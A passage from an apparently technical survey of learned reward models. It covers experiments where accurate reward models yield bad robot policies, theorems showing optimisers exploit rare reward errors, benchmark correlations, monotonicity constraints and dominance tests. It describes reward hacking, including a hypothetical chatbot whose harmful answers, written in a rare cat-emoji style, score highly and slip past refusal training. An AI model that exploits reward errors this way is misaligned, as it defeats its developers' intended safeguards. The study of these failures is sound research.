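Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and the labels. Reacher's inputs included distractors, such as joint angles and rotation speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. Removing all of them improved the policy drastically but test accuracy only slightly. The policy's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors is only a partial remedy, however. It didn't help in Feeding, because the model misused the signed distance, which is a relevant attribute.

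In one experiment, getting fewer than 3% of the labels wrong led to far worse policies than perfect labels did, even though test accuracy was at least as high. The labels were wrong because the simulated labeller chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking the better run. Across the noise experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy. In a linear model with plenty of data, random labelling mistakes mostly shrink the weights, but a neural network with many irrelevant inputs can go wrong in more ways.

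The researchers also used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is zero when they are equivalent, to measure how far the reward models were from the true reward. On the Feeding states used for reward learning, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Even a direct comparison with the true reward can therefore rank the worse model higher if it uses the wrong states.

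Hiding a relevant attribute did even more harm. In a separate Feeding experiment, a reward model that received every relevant attribute led to a success rate of 97.3%. When the reward model had no information about the food, the rate fell to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without that information, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the policy's limited view.

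The learned reward for the itching task failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. The network already received the positions and forces that define scratching, but it had not learned to combine them.

The one partial exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. The policy trained with the reward learned from the largest dataset succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained with the true reward, but here the reward model correctly scored the better policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the policy's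 training.

### When low error guarantees a good policy

These experiments used small networks, synthetic labels and a few tasks, so they leave open how general the problem is. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) studied that question mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst, and a reward model's error as a fraction of the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

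Their first results are reassuring. If every combination of state and action has some probability in the data, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. A sufficient condition is

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range of J / range of R) · D_min · L

where R is the true reward for one step, J is a policy's total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. The factors before D_min multiply to at most 1/√2. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would not help much.

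For a fixed ε, many datasets are unsafe because errors on rare data, such as collisions, barely affect the average. If a bad policy's states and actions together make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can give them the maximum reward and equal the true reward everywhere else. This model is wrong on less than ε of the data, and never by more than the reward range, so its average error as a fraction of that range is below ε. But no policy can score higher than the bad one under this model, so a perfect optimiser may choose it.

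If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no states or actions, no dataset can cover them all well enough. For an ε of 1%, that means a hundred policies. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests but could write a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the training data, and the reward model can score harmful answers in that style highly while barely increasing its training error.

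The usual penalty for drifting from the original language model does not rule this out. The formula given earlier for the best policy implies that a response with probability p under the original model reaches about even odds once its score exceeds the others by β·ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-billion response and β = 0.05, that is about one point. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF, showing that if, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad response a low enough probability, then comparisons of the model's own responses are an unsafe dataset.

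These worst-case theorems prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce one. They also assume that the policy is exactly optimal for the reward model. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. They call their results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

Very rare errors are less worrying if optimisation is imperfect. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, over a limited time. In this method, a response's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. For a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, they proved that reward errors barely change the result if they affect only responses that start below a certain probability.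 A short training run is therefore unlikely to discover the cat-emoji style. But this threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, and the result does not cover errors on responses the policy already writes often, such as padded ones.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy still gives some information about the policy that a reward model will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. They then optimised a language model against each copy with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and separately with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the outcome as a share of the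 improvement that optimising the true reward would have brought.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

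This design probably overstates how useful accuracy is. The ten reward models differed in how many randomly chosen labels were wrong, the kind of fault that accuracy measures best. Wen and colleagues did not include models with a reversed preference on one rare attribute, so the correlation of 0.61 does not show that accuracy would detect one.

Newer benchmarks give mixed results. In RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the score was mainly useful for identifying bad ones. Most models that scored between about 50 and 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers produced poor policies because they came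 from a different line of language models, or had been trained on different prompts, than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relationship when they trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if the worse responses all score below the policy's current average, since training will usually make those responses less likely anyway. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

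*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two comparable benchmarks reached only 0.03 to 0.14. All these values could come from ranking just six models, in which case none would be distinguishable from chance.

In the most recent test, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to compare two responses and write a verdict. Some of these judges reasoned before the verdict and others gave it immediately. They used the judges to train policies that write stories, with a larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the reference for quality. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often at every size. Yet the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of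 eight matched settings, five of them by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

That ranking depends on a reference that is itself a learned model and also answers without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best stories in two of the settings, the policies from the immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of these policies' stories began with the same line, although the reference rated them highly. If the reference undervalues variety, that bias affects both the accuracy figures and the policy ratings. The same concern applies to the other studies that use a reward model as the ground truth.

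A policy can also turn out badly even if its reward model makes no ordering errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write. They treated one reward model as the truth and made a copy with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. The copy was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than models with 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, though, the true reward under less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that models with high accuracy on other systems' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training it. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own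 responses.

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues object more generally to judging reward models by the policies they train, because unstable training can make a good reward model look bad, as in HalfCheetah. They instead start from a policy that imitates the behaviour people rejected and improve it step by step towards the behaviour people preferred. A good reward model should rank the resulting policies in that order. This method avoids training a new policy for every reward model, but it assumes that the preferred behaviour is optimal and tests only policies between the rejected and preferred behaviour in the data. In Feeding, the sequence would probably run from spilled food to successful feeding and never include a spoon behind the head.

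## Stating the expected directions and building them into the model

A sign error can leave held-out accuracy almost unchanged, but developers can know the right sign for many attributes without data. For example, before fitting the model, a developer can write down that more collisions should lower the reward. They can then check the fitted model against that statement, or restrict the model so that the statement always holds.

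### A record of expected directions

The record has one line per attribute, giving its unit, its expected direction, where that direction holds, and who decided. It should be written before fitting, because someone who has already seen a positive weight on hard braking can usually think of a reason for it. Part of such a record might look like this:

| Attribute | Unit | More of it should | Where this holds | Who decided |
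|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | number per trip | lower the reward | everywhere | safety engineers |
| Travel time | minutes | lower the reward | everywhere, at a given speed and route | passenger panel |
| Speed | km/h | no fixed direction | best value depends on the road | safety engineers |
| Factual errors | number per answer | lower the reward | except where the user asks for fiction | editors |
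| Length | words | no fixed direction | depends on the request | editors |
| Refusal | yes or no | no fixed direction | good for dangerous requests, bad for harmless ones | policy team |

A direction describes what happens when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write this condition as

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0

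where z is an attribute that should never lower the score f, and x stands for all the others. The direction can therefore depend on which other attributes the model includes. If it includes travel time but not speed, a shorter trip may simply be a more dangerous one, and "less time is better" no longer holds everywhere.

Wang and Gupta treat directions as social norms, which can conflict with the data. In one of their examples, a model learns to score job applicants from past scores that discriminated against older people, so it penalises long experience. Requiring that the score never fall as experience increases removes the penalty, but it may lower test accuracy because the test data contain the same discrimination. Such a constraint replaces the labellers' judgement with that of whoever chose it, so the record should name that person or group.

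Market researchers face the same choice in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much buyers value each product feature from their choices or ratings. Sawtooth Software's manual *Using Constraints in CVA/HB* recommends constraints only for attributes with an unambiguous order of preference, such as price or quality, because the same constraint applies to every respondent.

Constraining the direction of an attribute that has no fixed direction is an error. Suppose the best speed on a street is 50 km/h and the developer forces the reward never to fall as speed rises. The reward for 120 km/h then can't be lower than the reward for 50, however many people object to the higher speed. The signed distance in the feeding task has the same problem, since a higher value is better only until the spoon reaches the mouth.

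Often the developer can redefine such an attribute so that it has a direction. Speed can become the distance from a preferred speed, |speed − 50|, and a larger distance should always lower the reward. Refusal can be split into two attributes, refusing a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one. If the best value is unknown, the model can learn it under a unimodal constraint, which lets the reward rise to a single peak and then fall. *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) describes models with such constraints. The best length depends on the request, so it is often better to leave length unconstrained.

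### Bounds in a linear model

In a linear model, the developer first reverses the sign of every attribute that should lower the reward, for example by replacing the number of collisions with its negative. Every weight with an expected direction should then be zero or above, so the program minimises the usual loss subject to w ≥ 0 for those weights. A simple method is to take an ordinary step that reduces the loss, reset any of those weights that are negative to zero, and repeat. Weights on attributes without an expected direction are left unconstrained.

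A linear weight applies to every outcome, so the guarantee also covers outcomes that only an optimised policy would produce. But it doesn't cover the surrounding code, where a bug like the one in OpenAI's 2019 project could still reverse the sign of a correctly bounded reward.

Ordered categories need an extra coding step. *Summary of Van Horn's Comparison of Utility Constraint Methods for CBC* (Orme, 2024) describes thermometer coding, which gives each increase in level its own column. If the outcomes are no damage, a scrape, an injury and a death, their codes are 000, 100, 110 and 111. Each weight is the change in reward from one level to the next, so keeping all three weights at zero or below prevents a worse outcome from scoring higher than a milder one.

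A recent example of bounded weights comes from Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*. Their system steers two powered chairs side by side so that the passengers can talk. They fitted its weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. For each sampled instant, a program generated many short paths and treated the one closest to the driver's actual movement as the driver's choice. The model was

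P(i) = exp(−w·f_i) / Σ_j exp(−w·f_j), with w ≥ 0

where f_i lists the costs of path i. This is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to many, and the bound means that a higher cost never makes a path more attractive.

Most of these costs measure distance from a preferred value, because people don't want to maximize speed or the space between the chairs. Progress along the route is the only attribute people always want more of, so it enters with its sign reversed. Morales and Ferreri also drew a quarter of their 900 samples from moments when a chair was moving slowly, because the drivers were nearly always at cruising speed, and without slow moments the samples would have contained no information about the cost of standing still.

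The preferred values can be wrong even if every weight has the right sign. The chairs had a speed limiter set at 1.24 m/s, which lowered the estimated preferred speed on straight sections to 1.09 m/s, so the researchers used the limiter's speed instead. The drivers also alternated between two formations, with typical sideways separations of about 0.65 m and 1.41 m. The model allows only one preferred separation, and the automated chairs settled at about 1.16 m, between the two.

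Morales and Ferreri handled safety with separate rules that no weight can override. The rules block any move after which a chair could not brake clear of walls and objects. In 48 simulated runs, no chair hit a wall or a cone. Several weights in the final planner differ from the fitted ones, because a fit to single instants can't show effects that build up over a run. Developers who adjust weights in this way need to check the final values against the record too.

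### Monotone networks and lattices

A neural reward model doesn't have one weight per attribute, so its whole structure has to preserve the expected direction. A network alternates weighted sums with a fixed curve called an activation function. The usual method is to keep every weight at zero or above and use activation functions that never fall as their input rises. The model's output then can't fall when an input rises, because a chain of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing. The program can keep the weights non-negative by squaring them or taking their absolute values.

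The choice of activation function limits what such a network can learn. ReLU, a common activation, is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a network combining ReLU with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The sixtieth minute saved could then never be worth less than the first. S-shaped activations avoid this, but they make the network harder to train and bound its output, so beyond some point further harm would barely change the reward.

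Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers are enough to match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, if the activations level off on alternating sides. For example, the first and third layers can use ReLU, while the second uses its mirror image, which rises to zero and then stays flat. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead takes the minimum over several monotone branches and proves that these networks can approximate a broad class of monotone functions.

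A reward model usually has some attributes with an expected direction and others without one. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method for this case. The first layer restricts the signs of the weights only for attributes with an expected direction, and all later layers have non-negative weights. For example, if collisions are restricted to a negative direction and speed is unrestricted, more collisions cannot raise the reward, but more speed can raise or lower it.

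Lattice models are an alternative that is easier to inspect. A lattice is a table of rewards at the corners of a grid, and the model interpolates between them. With three attributes, each either low or high, the table has eight entries. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that the reward rises with an attribute everywhere if and only if it rises between every pair of neighbouring corners that differ in that attribute. Checking this for all D attributes takes D·2^(D−1) comparisons, which is 12 for three attributes but about 10 million for 20, so larger models combine several small lattices.

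### Penalties on wrong-signed gradients

Developers can also leave the network unrestricted and penalise wrong directions during training. For an attribute x that should lower the reward, the training objective becomes

loss + λ·Σ max(0, ∂r/∂x)

where the gradient ∂r/∂x is the rate at which the reward changes with x, the sum runs over the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Examples where the reward already falls with x add nothing. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) proposes a penalty of this kind that works with any deep network.

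*Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested such penalties on models that predict whether people drive, take public transport, or walk or cycle. These models use the same formula as reward models to turn scores into choices. The paper measured the share of cases in which raising an option's cost lowered its predicted chance of being chosen. On 1,000 trips from Chicago, the penalty raised this share from 66% to 98.5%. Accuracy barely changed in the best of three variants (70.5% to 70.3%) but fell to 67.6% in another. On 10,000 trips, the penalty raised the share from 89% to 99%.

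The penalty had its largest effect on unfamiliar data. When Feng and colleagues trained on the cheapest 80% of a sample of London trips and tested on the most expensive 20%, the network without the penalty responded to cost in the right direction in only 18.5% of cases, even though its accuracy was 77.7%. The best penalty raised the share of correct responses to cost to 97.9% and accuracy to 79.4%.

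These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the penalty will work everywhere. As Sartor and colleagues point out, developers usually apply it at the training examples, so it may not keep the direction right elsewhere. A policy can move much further from the data than the London test did. In Reacher, for example, the arm spun faster than in any recorded run. Adding artificial examples with extreme values would extend the penalty's coverage, but only to those points. Specialised solvers can sometimes prove that a trained network's output never moves in the wrong direction, but the proof can require too much computation to be practical.

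| Method | Does it guarantee the direction? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on linear weights | Yes, everywhere | A weight can be zero |
| Monotone network or lattice | Yes, everywhere, for the chosen attributes | The reward can be flat |
| Penalty on wrong-signed gradients | No, it only encourages it where the penalty applies | Wrong signs elsewhere |

A penalty on the size of all gradients, a common way to make networks smoother, is not a substitute for building in the expected directions. In Feng and colleagues' larger Chicago sample, it lowered the share of correct responses from 89% to between 71% and 86% because it made the network's predictions less sensitive to cost.

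### When a weight rests on its bound

In the earlier confounded example, forcing the collision weight to be zero or below changed the smallest fit from +0.4 per kilometre and +0.2 per collision to +0.5 per kilometre and 0 per collision. This removed the sign error but left collisions unpenalized. A policy trained on the first model would seek out collisions, while one trained on the second would accept any number of them to travel slightly further.

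When two trips differ only in a collision, the bounded model wrongly predicts that people's choices will split evenly. The fit to the data doesn't show this error, because both models predict people's choices in the confounded pairs exactly.

A weight that rests on its bound is therefore a warning about the data. The developer should always keep an unconstrained fit for comparison and look at how much the bound increases the total loss:

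- If the loss barely rises, the data contain too little information about the attribute. In the confounded example it doesn't rise at all. If three of five people choose the collision, the unconstrained weight is +0.41, and the bound adds only 0.1 to the total loss. The remedy is to collect more informative pairs.
- If the loss rises by more than about 2, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the data conflict with the record. In the earlier example with missing arrival times, the unconstrained weight was +0.57. With 1,000 such pairs, the bound adds about 39 to the total loss. The cause could be a missing attribute, reversed labels or a mistake in the record, and more data of the same kind won't help.

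Some ways of imposing a bound hide this warning. One method sets the collision weight to −exp(v) and trains v, so the weight is always negative and never exactly zero. In the confounded example without a penalty on large weights, the result depends on the starting point. If the distance weight starts at 0 and the collision weight at −1, training in small steps ends with weights of about +0.85 and −0.70. If the collision weight starts at −0.1 instead, they end at +0.55 and −0.10. Both results look reasonable and fit the data perfectly, but the collision weight mostly reflects its starting value.

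Another method replaces any wrong-signed value with zero inside the model. Feng and colleagues tried this on a model in which a small network sets each traveller's weights. It removed every wrong sign, but the model responded to cost in only 46% of cases with 1,000 Chicago trips and 43% with 10,000. A plain linear model responded to cost in more than 99% of cases in both samples, so the data did contain information about its effect. The method probably fails because a value replaced by zero no longer affects the loss, so training does little to restore it. Resetting the weight itself after each step, as in the simple program above, avoids this problem because the next step can still move the weight off the bound.

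Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing between these methods. Orme reports that Kevin Van Horn compared seven ways to constrain the effect of price in a study of cruise holidays. The methods' scores for predicting unseen choices ranged only from 0.4110 to 0.4128.

### Monotonicity of the learning process

So far, "monotonicity" has described how the reward changes with an attribute. In research on preference learning, it can also describe how the scores change when the dataset gains a comparison. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the score of response y can go down after someone says that they prefer y to response z.

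Bareilles and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a public preference dataset. After individual training steps, the score of the preferred response sometimes fell and the score of the rejected response sometimes rose.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, a companion paper by Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), shows that even in a linear model, learning that someone prefers an answer can lower that answer's score. Suppose the model scores answers only by their number of factual errors, with a weight that starts at zero. Answer y has one error and answer z has two. Learning that someone prefers y to z might move the weight to −0.5, which lowers y's score from 0 to −0.5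 and z's from 0 to −1.

What Bareilles and colleagues prove is that the gap between the two scores moves in the right direction. If a comparison with a small weight ε joins the data, then under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap changes by approximately

ε·(1 − P)·gᵀH⁻¹g

where P is the probability that the model already gave to the person's choice, g describes how the gap changes with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the loss. The result assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which makes the last factor positive whenever g is not zero. For linear models with a suitable penalty on the weights, the gap never shrinks even after large changes to the data. A guarantee for individual scores needs much stronger conditions, which Bareilles and colleagues consider highly unlikely to hold for language models. Fageot and colleagues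 identify a class of linear models that do have this guarantee. In simulations, some of these models also needed far fewer comparisons than a standard model to reach the same accuracy.

For a reward model, usually only the gap between scores matters, since comparisons don't determine their overall level. In the example with factual errors, the drop in y's score is sensible, because an answer without errors should now rank above it. The drop is more worrying in DPO, where it can make the language model less likely to write the response people preferred.

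This property does not prevent sign errors. In the confounded example, every new preference for the longer trip widens the gap in its favour, as the theorem predicts, but does so partly by raising the weight on collisions.

### When constraints are worth using

Constraints help most when data are scarce, as Feng and colleagues' results for 1,000 and 10,000 trips suggest. Even a large dataset can have too few examples of some cases. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. For some test scores with few students, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. A simpler model with both directions built in had a test accuracy of 94.97%, against 94.89% for the network, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy here.

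A correct sign can also be enough to repair a policy. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal. After 40 comparisons, a standard method had learned positive rewards everywhere, which encourages an agent to keep moving and never finish. When the researchers forced all rewards to be zero or below, the agent took the best route. The sizes of the rewards were still inaccurate, though. The learned reward's distance from the true one was 0.82, compared with 0.54 for a method that also used information about which states mattered.

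The main objection to constraints is that they can hide a fault without fixing it. Sawtooth Software's manual warns that values in the wrong order can produce nonsense results and undermine users' confidence. A constraint restores the expected order and users' confidence even if the data contain no information about the attribute. Keeping the unconstrained fit addresses much of this objection, but only if someone looks at that fit before release.

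Constraints also require named attributes, which makes them hard to use on text. A developer could count the factual errors in each answer, give the count to the reward model as an extra input, and constrain the reward never to rise as the count rises. But the answer's text is also an input, so adding a false statement changes both the text and the count, and the new text can raise the reward by more than the higher count lowers it. The same problem can appear in driving if a model's weight on collisions is bounded but its weight on impact force is not.

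A bound on a weight's sign does not determine how much one feature counts against another, since even a collision weight of −0.001 satisfies it. A developer can bound the ratio of two weights instead. In the confounded example, if one collision must lower the reward by at least as much as one kilometre raises it, the smallest weights that fit the comparisons are +1 for kilometres and −1 for collisions, which are the true weights. But the confounded comparisons contain no information about that bound, so the developer has to ask people directly about the tradeoff.

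## Testing pairs in which one option is better in every respect

Some comparisons have a right answer however people weigh the tradeoffs. If two drives are identical except that one has a collision, anyone who agrees that collisions are bad has to prefer the other drive. A dominance test runs pairs like this through the reward model and checks whether the better option gets the higher score. It needs no new labels, and it works on any model that returns a score.

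Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, define dominance one attribute at a time. In simplified notation, option A dominates option B if

s_k·(A_k − B_k) ≥ 0 for every attribute k

where s_k is +1 if more of the attribute is better and −1 if less is better. The dominance is strict if A is actually better on at least one attribute. The formula contains signs but no weights, so the record of expected directions is enough to apply it. Attributes without a fixed direction, such as speed or length, have no s_k. The safest course is to give them the same value in both options.

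Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, describe a much stronger condition called strong monotonicity, which requires the score to move in the expected direction with one attribute however the others change. A reward model that met this condition for scrapes could never score a trip with one scrape above a trip with none, even if the trip without a scrape killed someone. Dominance tests use the weak version, which applies only when the option that is better on one attribute is no worse on any other.

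### Building the pairs

The simplest way to build such a pair is to take a real outcome and make a worse copy of it. For driving, the developer copies a recorded trip and adds a collision. Any other input that the collision would necessarily change has to change too. If the model also receives impact force, a collision with zero force is an impossible input, and the model's score for it is little evidence of how it would score real crashes.

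A pair can test an attribute that isn't an input to the reward model. In the Feeding task, the input was a signed distance, and the reward model preferred a spoon behind the person's head. Comparing two runs that differed only in whether the spoon ended up at the mouth or ten centimetres behind it would have exposed this preference, but someone would have had to recognise that distance from the mouth was the attribute that mattered.

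For text, the developer takes a correct answer and makes one fact false, for example by changing a date from 1848 to 1884. Replacing a fact is better than inserting a false sentence, because an insertion also lengthens the answer, and a reward model that favours length may raise the score for that reason. If an insertion is unavoidable, the other answer needs a matching one. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) did this in 7,200 pairs of long answers, with false or harmful statements inserted into one answer and similar but true or harmless statements inserted at the same places in the other.

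Each attribute should first change alone, from an otherwise good outcome. The developer then repeats the change in outcomes that already have other faults, because the effect of a harm in a neural model can depend on what accompanies it. Suppose a trip's reward is

r = −2c − d + 2.5·c·d

where c is 1 if there was a collision and d is 1 if the car ran a red light. Starting from a clean trip, a collision lowers the reward from 0 to −2 and a red light lowers it to −1, so both tests pass. But if the car has already run a red light, a collision raises the reward from −1 to −0.5.

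Extreme values need their own pairs, because tests within the recorded range would have missed the arm speeds that the Reacher policy reached. For driving, the developer might compare nine collisions with ten, or repeat the collision pairs at twice the highest recorded speed.

A tie should count as a failure if the attribute matters. If the collision weight is at its bound of zero, both trips get the same score, and the model passes a test that only requires the less safe trip to score no higher. Even a drop of 0.01 gives the safer trip only a 50.25% predicted chance of being preferred. The developer should record the size of each drop and set a minimum drop for serious harms in advance.

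### What a pass proves

In a linear model, each attribute's weight is the same for every outcome, so one pair per attribute is enough to determine every sign. Anyone with access to the weights could read the signs directly, but pairs can also test the rest of the training code, which is where OpenAI's 2019 bug was.

This test works only if the two options in each pair differ in a single attribute. Suppose a reward model's weights are +0.3 per collision and −0.05 per minute, and the worse trip has one more collision and takes ten minutes longer. The worse trip's reward is lower by 0.2, so the model passes even though it rewards collisions.

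When a nonlinear model passes a test on one pair, the result shows only that it ranks that pair correctly. Sharma and Wehrheim describe a small decision tree that sets the size of loans. It classifies all five applicants in its training data correctly, and in those data a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. Yet for an applicant with an income of 30,000 and no children, extending the contract from 9 to 10 lowers the loan from high to medium. A test at any other contract length might have missed this error.

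Testing many random pairs gives a statistical guarantee instead. If a fraction p of all such pairs would fail, the chance that n independent pairs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact 95% upper limit on the rate of harm for small medical trials in which no patient was harmed. With 10 pairs and no failures, the exact limit on the failure rate is 26%, while the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of pairs, gives 30%. From about 30 pairs on, the two nearly agree. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 pairs can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 would fail.

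Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. The bound has further limits for reward models. It applies only to the kind of pairs the developer drew. A thousand pairs made from 50 base answers provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones, because pairs made from the same answer may all pass or all fail. Above all, training a policy can make rare failures common, and random pairs often miss them. If one pair in 10,000 fails, a test of 1,000 random pairs has a 90% chance of finding no failures.

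A directed search can find failures that random pairs miss. Sharma and Wehrheim's method trains a decision tree to reproduce the model's outputs on random inputs. A logic solver then looks for a pair in which the tree scores the better option lower, and the program tests that pair on the real model. If the real model doesn't make the same error, the program adds the model's outputs for that pair to the tree's training data and searches again.

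The researchers tested 90 classifiers on ordinary tables of data, with up to about 1,000 test pairs per method. Directed search found failures in 68 classifiers, random pairs chosen to be far apart found them in 58, and a standard random testing tool found them in 42. Ten of the classifiers came from LightGBM, which the researchers had set to guarantee the expected directions. Directed search still found failures in two of these ten, while neither random method found any. These two cases are a reason to run the test even on models with a monotonicity constraint, which should guarantee a pass. Random methods also found failures in nine classifiers where directed search found none, probably because the decision tree imitated the classifiers poorly on those datasets, so directed search isn't sufficient alone.

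### Listing failures by attribute

If a developer tests 20 attributes with 50 pairs each, a model that rewards collisions but is right about everything else passes 95% of the pairs despite failing every one about collisions. The results should therefore have one line per attribute, giving the number of pairs, the number of failures, the smallest drop in reward and the 3/n bound for that attribute. If the model passes all 50 pairs about factual errors, its failure rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 6%, however many pairs about other attributes it passed.

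In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges, which grade text according to written instructions. The judges had to decide whether records of AI agents' work broke a set of rules. The researchers edited 16 records to break the rules and 16 to comply with them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two violations and wrongly flagged four compliant records. Both judges were right in 26 of 32 cases, so their overall accuracy doesn't show that Claude was too lenient and Gemini too strict. The difference could partly be chance, because each test had only 16 records.

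Sometimes one result per attribute is still too coarse, because accuracy can depend on where the error appears in the answer. Huang and colleagues placed false and harmful statements at different points in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A reward model with a scoring head detected them more often near the end of the answer, and length made little difference. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was least accurate when the statements were in the middle, and its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer. A developer who puts every test error in the last paragraph would therefore overestimate how well the model with the scoring head detects errors.

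### Lessons from testing people

Health economists have used dominance tests on people for years. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between hypothetical treatments, and researchers fit weights to the choices with essentially the same formula used to fit a reward model. Many researchers add a question in which one treatment is better in every respect, to check that respondents understand the task and are paying attention.

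Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 discrete choice experiments published in 2015, of which 28 (25%) included a dominance test. Where the review had data, between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the worse option. The 21% came from a study in which neither option was truly dominant, and no other study exceeded 10%. Failure rates can be higher. *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (2025) reports that just over 78% of participants passed in practice questions.

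In 46% of the studies with a dominance test, researchers excluded people who failed it, sometimes in combination with other tests. In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) had already argued that this can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. People may also have reasons for a choice that looks irrational. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked respondents to think aloud and found that some assumed a more expensive medical test would be better quality. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) questioned the 34 of their 201 respondents who had failed a validity test. About 40% of the 34 gave reasons other than inattention or a mental shortcut.

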